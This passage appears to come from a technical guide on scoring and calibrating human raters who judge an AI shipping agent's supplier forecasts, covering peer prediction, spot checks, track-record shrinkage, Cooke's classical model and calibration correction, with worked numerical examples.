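In this example, *S* is one minus the Brier loss, so higher is better. A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 if Norvik delivers and 0.36 if it doesn't. With *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.1, a favourable sign gives a score of (0.9 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36) ÷ 0.7, or 1.131. An unfavourable sign gives (0.8 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.96) ÷ 0.7, or 0.274.

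| What Norvik will do | Chance of scoring 1.131 | Chance of scoring 0.274 | Average score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on time | 80% | 20% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fail | 10% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The average is right in both cases, so an honest report is still best, but only if raters haven't seen the sign. A rater who already knows the agent's statement is favourable will earn the most by reporting 1.0. The error rates must also fit the items. If the agent is more reliable about large suppliers than small ones, a single pair of rates will be wrong for both.

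The correction also adds noise, and adds much more when the sign is poor. If both error rates were 0.4, the two possible scores for a report of 0.8 would be 2.16 and −0.84, although true scores always lie between 0 and 1. The developer would need many more items to average out the noise. If the error rates sum to 1, the sign contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

When there is no outside sign, Liu and Chen use another rater's answer as the sign and estimate the error rates from how often raters agree. Three raters answer yes or no on each item, and the developer records how often each rater, each pair and all three say yes. If 70% of the statements are true and the raters have the same error rates as the shipping agent, each rater will say yes to 59% of the statements, each pair will both say yes to 45%, and all three will say yes to 36%.

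Two solutions fit those figures: the correct one, and one that swaps true and false, so that only 30% of the statements are true and raters get most of them wrong, rejecting 90% of the true ones and approving 80% of the false ones. To choose between them, the developer needs to know whether more than half of the statements are true, which past delivery records can usually show. If every rater always says yes, the estimated error rates add up to 1 and no rater earns anything.

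Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of human judgements about US capital cities, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. On one of the capital-city sets, it estimated error rates of 51% and 19%, close to the true 53% and 23%. On skin lesions, it estimated 13% and 29%, but the true rates were 29% and 43%. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so people who misread a lesion in the same way appear to confirm each other.

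The estimated Brier scores typically differed from the true ones by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the set. With an error of 0.04, a developer could still spot a poor rater, but an error of 0.14 could hide most ordinary differences between raters. The method also tracked true scores well in a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants. Replication Markets used this kind of score to award its monthly prizes.

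### Predicting what another rater will say

The simplest way to compare raters is to pay them when they agree, but raters can then earn less by honestly reporting unusual experiences. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A rater who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a rater paid only for agreement does best by reporting a good experience.

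Peer prediction fixes this by turning each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report. The organiser works out what someone with the reported experience should expect another rater to say, then scores that forecast against what the other rater says. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "good" with probability 0.54, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 0.71. Under the logarithmic rule, with higher scores being better, a rater who had the bad experience expects a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one.

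This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing only their own behaviour. But the proof assumes that the other rater is honest, and there are other equilibria. If everyone reports "good" regardless of their experience, each rater scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34. A rater who reports a bad experience instead scores −0.62. Honest raters would average about −0.63, so they would all earn more by agreeing to say "good" without trying the product.

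The organiser also needs to know a good deal in advance, including how often good and bad products lead to good experiences. Later schemes dropped that requirement, and some used reports on many items to reward honesty more than giving the same report every time. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that these schemes still have a gap because they assume that raters learn only one thing about each item. In practice, a student grading an essay can see its length and spelling at a glance, but has to read it to learn whether the argument works.

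A scheme that uses only the raters' reports can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of another feature that follows the same pattern. Suppose spelling varies between essays in exactly the same statistical pattern as quality. Students who all grade on spelling will earn the same reward as students who all grade on quality, without having to read the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that for every such scheme, there is some situation in which all raters are better off using the shortcut.

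People who rate AI answers can take many shortcuts. For example, they may all favour the longer or more confident answer without discussing it, and their agreement would look like good work.

### When plain spot checks do better

A developer with a trusted expert can have the expert check some of the items. The developer can then score raters against the expert on those items and against one another on the rest. A simpler option is to pay a flat amount for every unchecked item. Gao and colleagues found that the simpler option needs no more expert checks than the first, and can need fewer.

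Suppose careful reading costs a rater 20 cents' worth of effort per item, and a careful answer earns $1 more on average than a quick one when the expert checks the item. If unchecked items pay a flat rate, careful reading is worthwhile once the expert checks more than 20% of items, whatever the other raters do.

Now replace the flat pay with peer prediction, and suppose all the other raters judge by length. A rater who reads carefully will disagree with them and lose, say, 50 cents on each unchecked item. If *p* is the share of items that the expert checks, careful reading is now worthwhile only if

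$$p \times 1.00 > 0.20 + (1-p) \times 0.50$$

which requires checking about 47% of the items. The developer could instead leave the shortcut in place and aim only to make honest work pay more. That would still take at least 20%, because raters who use a shared shortcut match one another at least as well as honest raters do.

The result covers every scheme known to Gao and colleagues that works without prior knowledge of how raters' impressions vary, although some need an extra condition on their scoring rule. They also report that flat pay with spot checks worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class. They cite four studies of how people behave under peer prediction alone. People reported truthfully in three and colluded on uninformative answers in the other.

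Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They ask what share of items a developer would have to check to motivate raters as well as a given peer scheme does. In their simulation, 50 raters judged 50 items each, with five raters per item, and earned more for each rival they outscored. Simply rewarding agreement sustained moderate effort better than checking 60% of the items did. Several schemes that were more elaborate did slightly worse than checking 50%.

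The simulated raters, however, always reported what they saw, so they couldn't coordinate on a shortcut. That is probably why plain agreement did so well, even though it is one of the easiest schemes to exploit. Xu and colleagues asked how clearly a score reflects one rater's extra effort when the others are honest, which is a different question from the one Gao and colleagues studied, how to rule out raters coordinating to avoid effort.

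A developer's choice depends on whether the items offer raters an obvious shortcut. Long AI answers do, so spot checks are safer for them. Plain forecasts about suppliers may not, especially if raters work separately and never learn who else judged the same item. A few spot checks can also reveal whether raters are using a shortcut, because raters who do will agree with one another much more than with the expert.

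### Predicting another group, or the last forecaster

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters predict the typical forecast of another group of skilled forecasters and score better the closer they come. For example, two groups of raters who can't communicate could each predict the other's median for Norvik. If each group expects the other to try to be accurate, an accurate estimate is the obvious one to report.

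This gives raters a reason to hide what only they know. A rater who has heard that Norvik's furnace is broken may put the chance of delivery at 0.3 but expect the other group to say 0.7. That rater will score best by reporting 0.7. The method works better for questions where everyone has the same evidence and has to think hard about it than for questions that depend on private information.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) also try to draw out private information. Their forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. If that probability is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The final forecast is then used for scoring in place of the outcome.

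Forecasters earn money for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose a rater moves the forecast for Norvik from 0.6 to 0.8. If the final forecast is 0.9, the rater earns 0.19. If it is 0.5, the rater loses 0.20. Raters who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, so the market pays nothing if nobody contributes information.

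The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Without the flat fee, a forecaster near the end could mislead the final one and profit from the result. A much earlier forecaster has less influence on the final one, who will also have seen many other people's evidence. Nobody knows when the market will close, so even those who end up with the flat fee have a reason to forecast carefully.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if all forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, update them perfectly, and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. Real raters will often break these assumptions. For example, if 15 raters have all read the same optimistic press release, the final forecaster may count it 15 times, and the market will reward everyone who repeated it. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that experiments with peer-based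 schemes, including reciprocal scoring, are few and have had mixed results.

### Scoring against a later consensus

Community Notes scores its raters against a consensus that forms after they have rated. Ratings made after that don't count, so nobody can earn credit by copying a settled verdict. A note needs support from contributors who have tended to disagree in the past, not just a majority. This makes it harder for one political faction to decide what counts as correct. But an accurate note on a divisive subject may never win that support, and then contributors who recognised its accuracy early get no credit.

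Scoring raters against consensus can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the majority is right about 80 of 100 statements. Hugo always votes with the majority, so he is right about 80. Grace is right about 90, including 15 of the 20 that the majority gets wrong. Scored against consensus, Hugo gets 100 and Grace gets 80, although she is right about ten more statements than he is. Of the 20 points she loses, 15 are for statements she judged correctly.

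Even so, consensus can be a useful measure of honest raters. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, study whether a rater's reward reflects the quality of their work. A scheme can give everyone the right incentive on average and still be very unfair to individuals. They point out that a student with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not in the same position as one who gets a B.

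One study compared peer prediction schemes in simulated classes and on real peer grades from four semesters of a university algorithms course. One baseline scored students by the squared distance between their marks and the average mark for the same piece of work. The standard peer prediction schemes mostly tracked grading quality less well than simple baselines did. But the schemes that tracked it best were also the most vulnerable to students who reported strategically. In some cases, adding a statistical model of each grader's harshness and reliability improved both how well a scheme tracked grading quality and how well it resisted strategic reporting.

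This matters for a rater's record, which has to measure individual raters as well as motivate them. A developer can score raters against consensus fairly safely if the raters don't know about it and little depends on the scores. Once their pay depends on the scores, raters have good reason to guess what other raters will say.

Including a rater's own answer in the group average makes the rater seem closer to the group than they are. With four graders, a student whose mark is four points from the average of the other three is only three points from the average of all four. Leaving out the rater's own answer fixes this, though it makes little difference in groups as large as the one that Witkowski and colleagues studied.

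### Letting outcomes take over

Scoring raters at the end of February on the orders already delivered would be misleading, because almost all the outcomes known by then will be successes. "Norvik will deliver by 31 March" can become true on any day, but it usually becomes false only at the deadline.

Suppose 70 of 100 suppliers will deliver on time, and 40 have done so by the end of February. On those 40, an overconfident rater who gave every supplier 0.95 has a Brier loss of 0.0025, while a calibrated rater who gave every supplier 0.7 has a loss of 0.09. On 31 March, when all 100 outcomes are known, the order reverses, with the overconfident rater at 0.27 and the calibrated rater at 0.21. The developer should wait until a whole batch has passed its deadline before adding any of it to the record.

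Early and real scores also need a common scale. A real Brier loss includes the randomness of the outcome, so even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.21 when events have a 0.7 chance. A proxy loss doesn't include that randomness and can be close to zero. For each type of score, the developer can subtract the average loss of all raters on the same items from each rater's loss to measure how much better or worse that rater did than average.

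If *D*ₑ is this difference on the early scores and *D*ᵣ is the difference on *n* real outcomes, a simple way to combine them is

$$D = \frac{k\,D_e + n\,D_r}{k+n}$$

Here *k* is the number of real outcomes that the early score counts for. Suppose *k* is 20, and Ines has an early loss 0.03 below average but a real loss 0.02 above average. After ten outcomes, her combined figure is 0.013 better than average. If her real results stay the same, it is 0.008 worse than average after 60 outcomes, because the real outcomes then outweigh the early score.

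The developer can choose *k* by finding the value that would have best predicted raters' later results in earlier batches. *k* should be lower if raters have since learned how the early score works, because they may now be trying to raise that score. The developer can also use each finished batch to check how often the shipping agent was wrong and whether the average forecast was too extreme or not extreme enough, then update the error rates and the stand-in before scoring the next batch.

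## Telling skill from luck with few outcomes

Kira and Jonas have judged the same 30 suppliers, all the delivery notes are in, and Kira's average Brier score is slightly better. Before trusting her more, the developer needs to know how much of her lead could be luck.

Suppose their true averages, the scores they would reach over thousands of similar items, are 0.18 for Kira and 0.20 for Jonas. On any one item, the difference between their scores can be far above or below 0.02. If the standard deviation of this difference is 0.15, which is about what two raters produce when their probabilities for an even-odds event differ by 0.15, then the average difference over *n* items has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*. Kira's chance of being ahead therefore grows slowly as *n* increases.

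| Items both have judged | Standard error of the difference | Chance that Kira leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 66% |
| 30 | 0.027 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 91% |
| 225 | 0.010 | 98% |

It takes 225 items for the true gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than luck. The Good Judgment Project data that Witkowski and colleagues analysed implied a similar pace, with scores on 30 real outcomes identifying the better of two forecasters about 82% of the time.

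If σ is the standard deviation on one item and *d* is the true gap, reaching two standard errors takes

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

items. A gap of 0.05 needs only 36, while a gap of 0.01 needs 900. A developer can therefore spot a poor rater within a few weeks but may never have enough outcomes to rank two good ones.

Picking the best of many raters is riskier than comparing two. If 100 raters were all equally good, their averages over 30 items would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the luckiest would typically finish 0.05 above the group's average. That is more than twice Kira's real advantage over Jonas. The simplest protection is to choose the leaders on one batch of items and measure their skill on the next.

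### Outcomes that arrive together

This arithmetic assumes that luck on one item is independent of luck on the others, which is not true of state results in a US presidential election. If the polls underestimate a candidate in Ohio, they have probably done so in Pennsylvania too, and a rater who happened to favour that candidate will beat a better-informed rater in one state after another. Ratings of suppliers have the same problem when a strike closes a port that many of them use.

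Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If *m* items depend on each event, and the score differences on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* items are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 state results count as about 3.2 items. Splitting the election into hundreds of county results with the same correlation would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. If the supplier forecasts come in groups of five that share a port, again with a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 495 of them to match 225 independent ones.

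The developer can calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation. For each event, the developer averages the two raters' score difference over all the items that share it, then treats that average as one observation. Forty suppliers spread across 20 ports then provide more evidence than 200 suppliers spread across five.

Repeated forecasts of the same event need similar treatment. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could revise their answers until a question closed. The project averaged each person's daily scores into one score per question, so a question that stayed open for 300 days didn't count 300 times (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020, *Small steps to accuracy*).

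### When raters judge different items

Raw averages can rank raters in the wrong order even when luck has no effect. Lena mostly judges first orders from new suppliers, which are hard to predict, while Marek mostly judges repeat orders from established ones.

| | Lena | Marek | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on repeat orders | 0.05 (20 items) | 0.08 (80 items) | 0.07 |
| Brier score on first orders | 0.22 (80 items) | 0.25 (20 items) | 0.24 |
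| Raw average | 0.186 | 0.114 | |
| Average difference from all raters | 0.02 better | 0.01 worse | |

Lena is better at both kinds of order, but her raw average is much worse because most of her items were hard.

Comparing two raters only on items they have both judged removes the problem. It also cancels some of the luck, since a supplier that surprises everyone hurts both scores. If Kira and Jonas had judged separate items of equal difficulty, and each one's score had a standard deviation of 0.18 per item, the developer would have needed about 650 items from each of them instead of 225. But two raters often share few items. In a pool of 100 raters with three on each item, someone who judges 100 items shares about two with any given colleague.

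The last row of the table comes from subtracting the crowd's average score on each item, which uses all the items. The developer does the same subtraction when combining early and real scores. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores on each question, because forecasters in the Good Judgment Project chose their own questions and could have improved their raw scores by choosing easy ones.

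Crowd-relative scores have their own bias if the crowd changes from item to item. If the strongest raters all preferred first orders, Lena would be compared with the best raters, and her relative score would look ordinary. Tournament organisers could not easily prevent this, but a developer can by assigning items to raters at random. Scores should also compare answers given at about the same time, since an outcome is easier to forecast in March than in the previous December.

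Item-response models, which come from the design of exams, estimate the raters' skill and the items' difficulty together. In a common version, a rater with skill θ gets an item right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong raters from weak ones. Take an item of average difficulty (*b* = 0), which an average rater (θ = 0) gets right half the time. If *a* is 2, a rater with a skill of 1 gets it right 88% of the time, so a right answer is good evidence of skill. If *a* is 0.3, the same rater gets it right only 57% of the time, and the answer is worth much less. Versions for probability forecasts replace right and wrong with a continuous measure of accuracy, and some also allow for the time left until the outcome.

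The more complicated models have not clearly outperformed simpler methods. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews results from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament. Item-response scores were slightly less consistent from one set of questions to another than a simpler transformed Brier score. They explained more of the variation in later accuracy in some analyses, but weighting a crowd's forecasts by them added little accuracy. For a developer who assigns items at random, subtracting the crowd's average is probably enough.

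### Pulling short records towards the average

A rater who is 0.05 better than the group after ten items has probably been lucky as well as good. The best guess at the rater's true average therefore lies somewhere between the observed score and the group's. If *x* is the rater's average after *n* items, adjusted for difficulty, and *g* is the group's, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = g + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(x - g), \qquad k = \frac{\text{variance of one item's score}}{\text{variance of true skill between raters}}$$

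Statisticians call this shrinkage. It has the same form as the formula that shifts weight from early scores to real outcomes, but with the group's average in place of the early score.

To see the size of the effect, let the standard deviation be 0.11 for a rater's relative score on one item and 0.02 for true skill. Then *k* is about 30. Take a rater with an average of 0.15 in a group that averages 0.20:

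| Items in the record | Weight on the rater's own score | Estimated true average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.188 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.157 |

Shrinkage can also change how raters rank. A newcomer who scores 0.05 better than the group over ten items has an estimated lead of 0.013 after shrinkage. A veteran who scores 0.03 better over 200 items has an estimated lead of 0.026 and should rank higher.

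The developer can estimate *k* from past records by splitting each rater's items at random into two halves of *m* items and correlating the two halves' scores across raters. If the correlation is *r*, then *k* is *m*(1 − *r*)/*r*. For example, halves of 50 items with a correlation of 0.63 give a *k* of about 30. Items that depend on the same event should all go into the same half, or shared luck will look like skill.

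The right value of *k* depends on who the raters are. Mellers and colleagues found a reliability of 0.88 for scores in the Good Judgment Project. This implies a *k* of about 16 if the reliability is for the 121 questions the average forecaster answered, or 27 if it is for all 199. But only some of those forecasters had training, and only some worked in teams, which widened the differences between them. Raters who have all passed the same hiring test may differ less, in which case *k* would be higher and the developer should trust short records less.

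### Does forecasting skill last?

A long record is useful only if the differences it measures persist. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran for four seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions.

Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters once 25 questions had closed, when the average forecaster had answered 15 of them. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. Early scores therefore contained information about skill, but this result doesn't show that 15 answers are enough to rank two people, because luck largely averages out in groups of 100.

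At the end of each season, the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group to join small teams of "superforecasters" for the next one. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports, citing the book *Superforecasting*, that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' results in consecutive years was 0.65.

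With a correlation of 0.65, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average one year should expect to finish about 1.3 above it the next. Yet according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in either of two consecutive years. A likely reason is that they now worked in teams with other excellent forecasters, and the project's experiments had already shown that teamwork improved accuracy. The paper describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The 70% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for top raters who go on working alone.

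Other measures of persistence are lower. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.18 for traders in the project's prediction markets, who were ranked by earnings. Forecasters received a typical score on the leaderboard for every question they skipped, which may have hidden some differences in skill.

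When Atanasov and Himmelstein instead split each person's questions at random, scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. Random halves cover the same months and often related events, so this figure partly reflects shared luck and how much effort the person made at the time. A developer who plans to rely on last year's scores should expect a correlation closer to the season-to-season figures.

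The Hybrid Forecasting Competition recruited 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and these are the forecasters who most resemble paid raters. Their scores on two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for 326 volunteers in the previous season. The paid workers answered about 55 questions each on average, while the volunteers answered about 14, so luck affected the workers' scores less. The higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the workers differed more from one another in skill.

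### Past accuracy compared with tests and habits

New raters have no record, so a developer might hope to identify good ones by testing them or watching how they work. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several such measures of skill in 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters. When a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they calculated it on half of each person's questions and used it to predict accuracy on the other half.

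| Measure | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the average forecast | 0.60 |
| Making small updates | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best guide, and forecasters' own view of their expertise was useless. The figure for intelligence was low, but it might be higher among a wider range of applicants. The project's volunteers were well above average in intelligence, and a test can't separate people who all do well on it.

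How forecasters update their forecasts reflects several kinds of skill. A forecaster who moves from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has an average update of 28 points. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made smaller changes were more accurate, mainly because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. Small updates are therefore a useful sign of skill, but telling a poor forecaster to make smaller changes would not improve a bad first forecast. The supplier raters answer only once, on 31 December, so the developer could learn from their updates only if it let them revise their answers during the 90 days.

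Combining measures helps to predict accuracy. In the data that Mellers and colleagues analysed, intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. How often forecasters updated and how long they spent on each question together had a correlation of 0.54, and adding those first three measures, training and teamwork raised it to 0.64. The researchers fitted these combinations to the same forecasts they used to test them, so the correlations would be lower for new forecasts.

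Tests are most useful in the first few weeks. In both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, once about 20 questions had resolved, forecasters' records predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. Those records covered activity as well as accuracy. In the volunteer season, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved.

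Better tests may extend that period. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a newer test from the Forecasting Research Institute that predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.8, as strong as the one for past accuracy in the table. But the two correlations come from different people and questions, so they don't show that the test could replace a track record.

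### Cooke's classical model

In some fields, the most important outcomes may not arrive for decades. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model for such cases. It weights experts' judgements by how well they do on other questions from their field. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The organiser asks each expert for ranges, compares them with known values, and calculates how plausible it is that the expert's probabilities are right.

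For example, the developer could ask raters how many days each of ten past orders took. For each order, a rater gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If *s*ⱼ is the share of the *n* true values that fall in bin *j*, the calibration score is

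$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2n \sum_j s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a rater whose ranges were right would see a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The informativeness score is higher when the ranges are narrow, so a rater can't do well by saying that every order takes between one day and ten years. The rater's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organiser can set it to zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off.

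With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated rater should expect about one true value to fall outside the range. The calibration score drops steeply as that number rises:

| True values outside the range, out of 10 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

These scores apply when the misses are split equally between the two ends and the other values are split equally between the two middle bins. If two raters' ranges are equally informative, the rater with two misses gets about eight times the weight of the rater with four.

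Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens with teachers and students at a technical training institution. On technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and informativeness.

*Expert elicitation*, by Colson and Cooke, reviewed 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. The low share of accurate experts is a good reason to test experts, even if an organiser ends up weighting them equally.

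It is harder to tell whether the weights work on questions that were not used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticises an earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens, which covered 45 studies, for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. The comparison also measured success by the product of calibration and informativeness, which is the quantity the weights reward, so both choices favoured Cooke's method.

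Later work tried to fix the first problem with cross-validation, which sets the weights on some of the known-answer questions and tests them on the others. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* did this for experts estimating whether two species of invasive fish would establish themselves in Lake Erie. The performance-weighted combination did somewhat worse on questions that weren't used to set the weights, but it still beat equal weights. This is better evidence, but it still tests the weights only on known-answer questions, and experts who can estimate recorded facts about fish may be less reliable about an invasion that has yet to happen.

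Critics also object that the weights depend on too few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Bolger and Rowe argued that ten questions are not enough to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. For example, ten orders delayed by the same storm provide little more evidence than one. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a design-effect correction for this dependence.

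The objection is a strong one against drawing fine distinctions between experts, but the weights can still improve a combined estimate if they mostly reduce the influence of very poor judges. Evidence from forecasting crowds is mixed. Atanasov and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that weighting forecasters by past performance made the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts more accurate. They also cite a 2005 study by Chen, Chu and colleagues that found no benefit from weighting by past accuracy.

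A cautious developer could shrink the weights themselves. For three equally informative raters with the calibration scores in the table, the classical model without a cut-off would give weights of about 89%, 11% and 0.2%. With ten questions and a *k* of 30, the developer would take a quarter of each weight from the model and three-quarters from an equal split, which gives 47%, 28% and 25%. The best *k* for weights may differ from the best one for Brier scores, so the developer should choose it by testing several values on questions not used to set the weights.

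## Correcting overconfident and underconfident raters

A developer can use a rater's long record to correct her probabilities as well as to rank her. If the things she calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, the developer can tell her and hope she adjusts, or say nothing and treat her next 90% as 80%.

### Drawing a calibration table

A calibration table groups a rater's resolved items by stated probability and shows the share of each group that came true. Nadia has judged 100 difficult orders using only four probabilities, and half of the orders arrived on time.

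| Stated probability | Items | Arrived on time | Share | Squared gap between share and stated probability | Squared gap between share and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| All items | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.01 (average) | 0.05 (average) |

Every share is closer to 50% than the probability Nadia stated, which is the pattern of an overconfident rater. An underconfident rater shows the opposite pattern. For example, 85% of the orders they put at 0.7 might arrive.

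Most raters use more than four numbers, so the developer has to group nearby ones. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) sorted the Good Judgment Project's forecasts into groups about five percentage points wide. They also folded the scale in half, so that a 10% chance of an event counted as 90% confidence that it would not happen. Folding puts more items in each row, but it can hide optimism. A rater who overestimates every supplier's chance of delivering by ten points is overconfident when predicting deliveries and underconfident when predicting failures, and these errors can cancel in a folded table.

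Each row of Nadia's table has 25 items, so a share of 80% has a standard error of 8 points, and luck could explain the gap in any one row. All four gaps are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single gap.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts. If *n*ₖ items share the stated probability *f*ₖ, *ō*ₖ is the share of them that came true, and *ō* is the share of all *N* items that came true, then

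$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A rater scores better with a low calibration term and a high discrimination term (which forecasting researchers usually call "resolution"). The uncertainty term is the score a rater would get by giving every item the same probability, equal to the share of all items that came true. It depends on the items, so the rater can't change it.

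Nadia's score, calculated from her table, is 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21. Ana gave every supplier 0.7, so her score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Ben discriminated perfectly but was poorly calibrated, so his score is 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.16. A perfect correction would remove the first term and reduce his score to zero.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated rater who used Nadia's four probabilities equally often would still have a calibration term of about 0.006 on average with 100 items, by chance. The split is also only approximate when a group contains different stated probabilities.

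### Correcting the numbers

The simplest correction would replace each stated probability with the share from its row. But luck affects every row, and with short records the developer could end up reading a 0.7 as more likely than a 0.8. It is safer to fit a smooth curve to the whole table:

$$\text{logit}(\text{corrected}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{stated}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

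The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and *a* is 0. A stated probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, which converts back to odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.79.

The developer finds *a* and *b* by logistic regression, which chooses the pair that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Nadia's table gives almost exactly *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0. Other raters need other corrections:

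| Stated | Overconfident (*b* = 0.6, *a* = 0) | Underconfident (*b* = 1.5, *a* = 0) | Too optimistic (*b* = 1, *a* = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Witkowski and colleagues used this formula with *b* = 2 and *a* = 0 to push an average forecast away from 0.5.

When *a* is 0, setting *b* below 1 moves every report towards 0.5. That suits Nadia's orders, but it would be wrong for an overconfident rater whose suppliers deliver 70% of the time. With *b* = 0.6, setting *a* to 0.34 leaves a report of 0.7 unchanged and moves the others towards 0.7.

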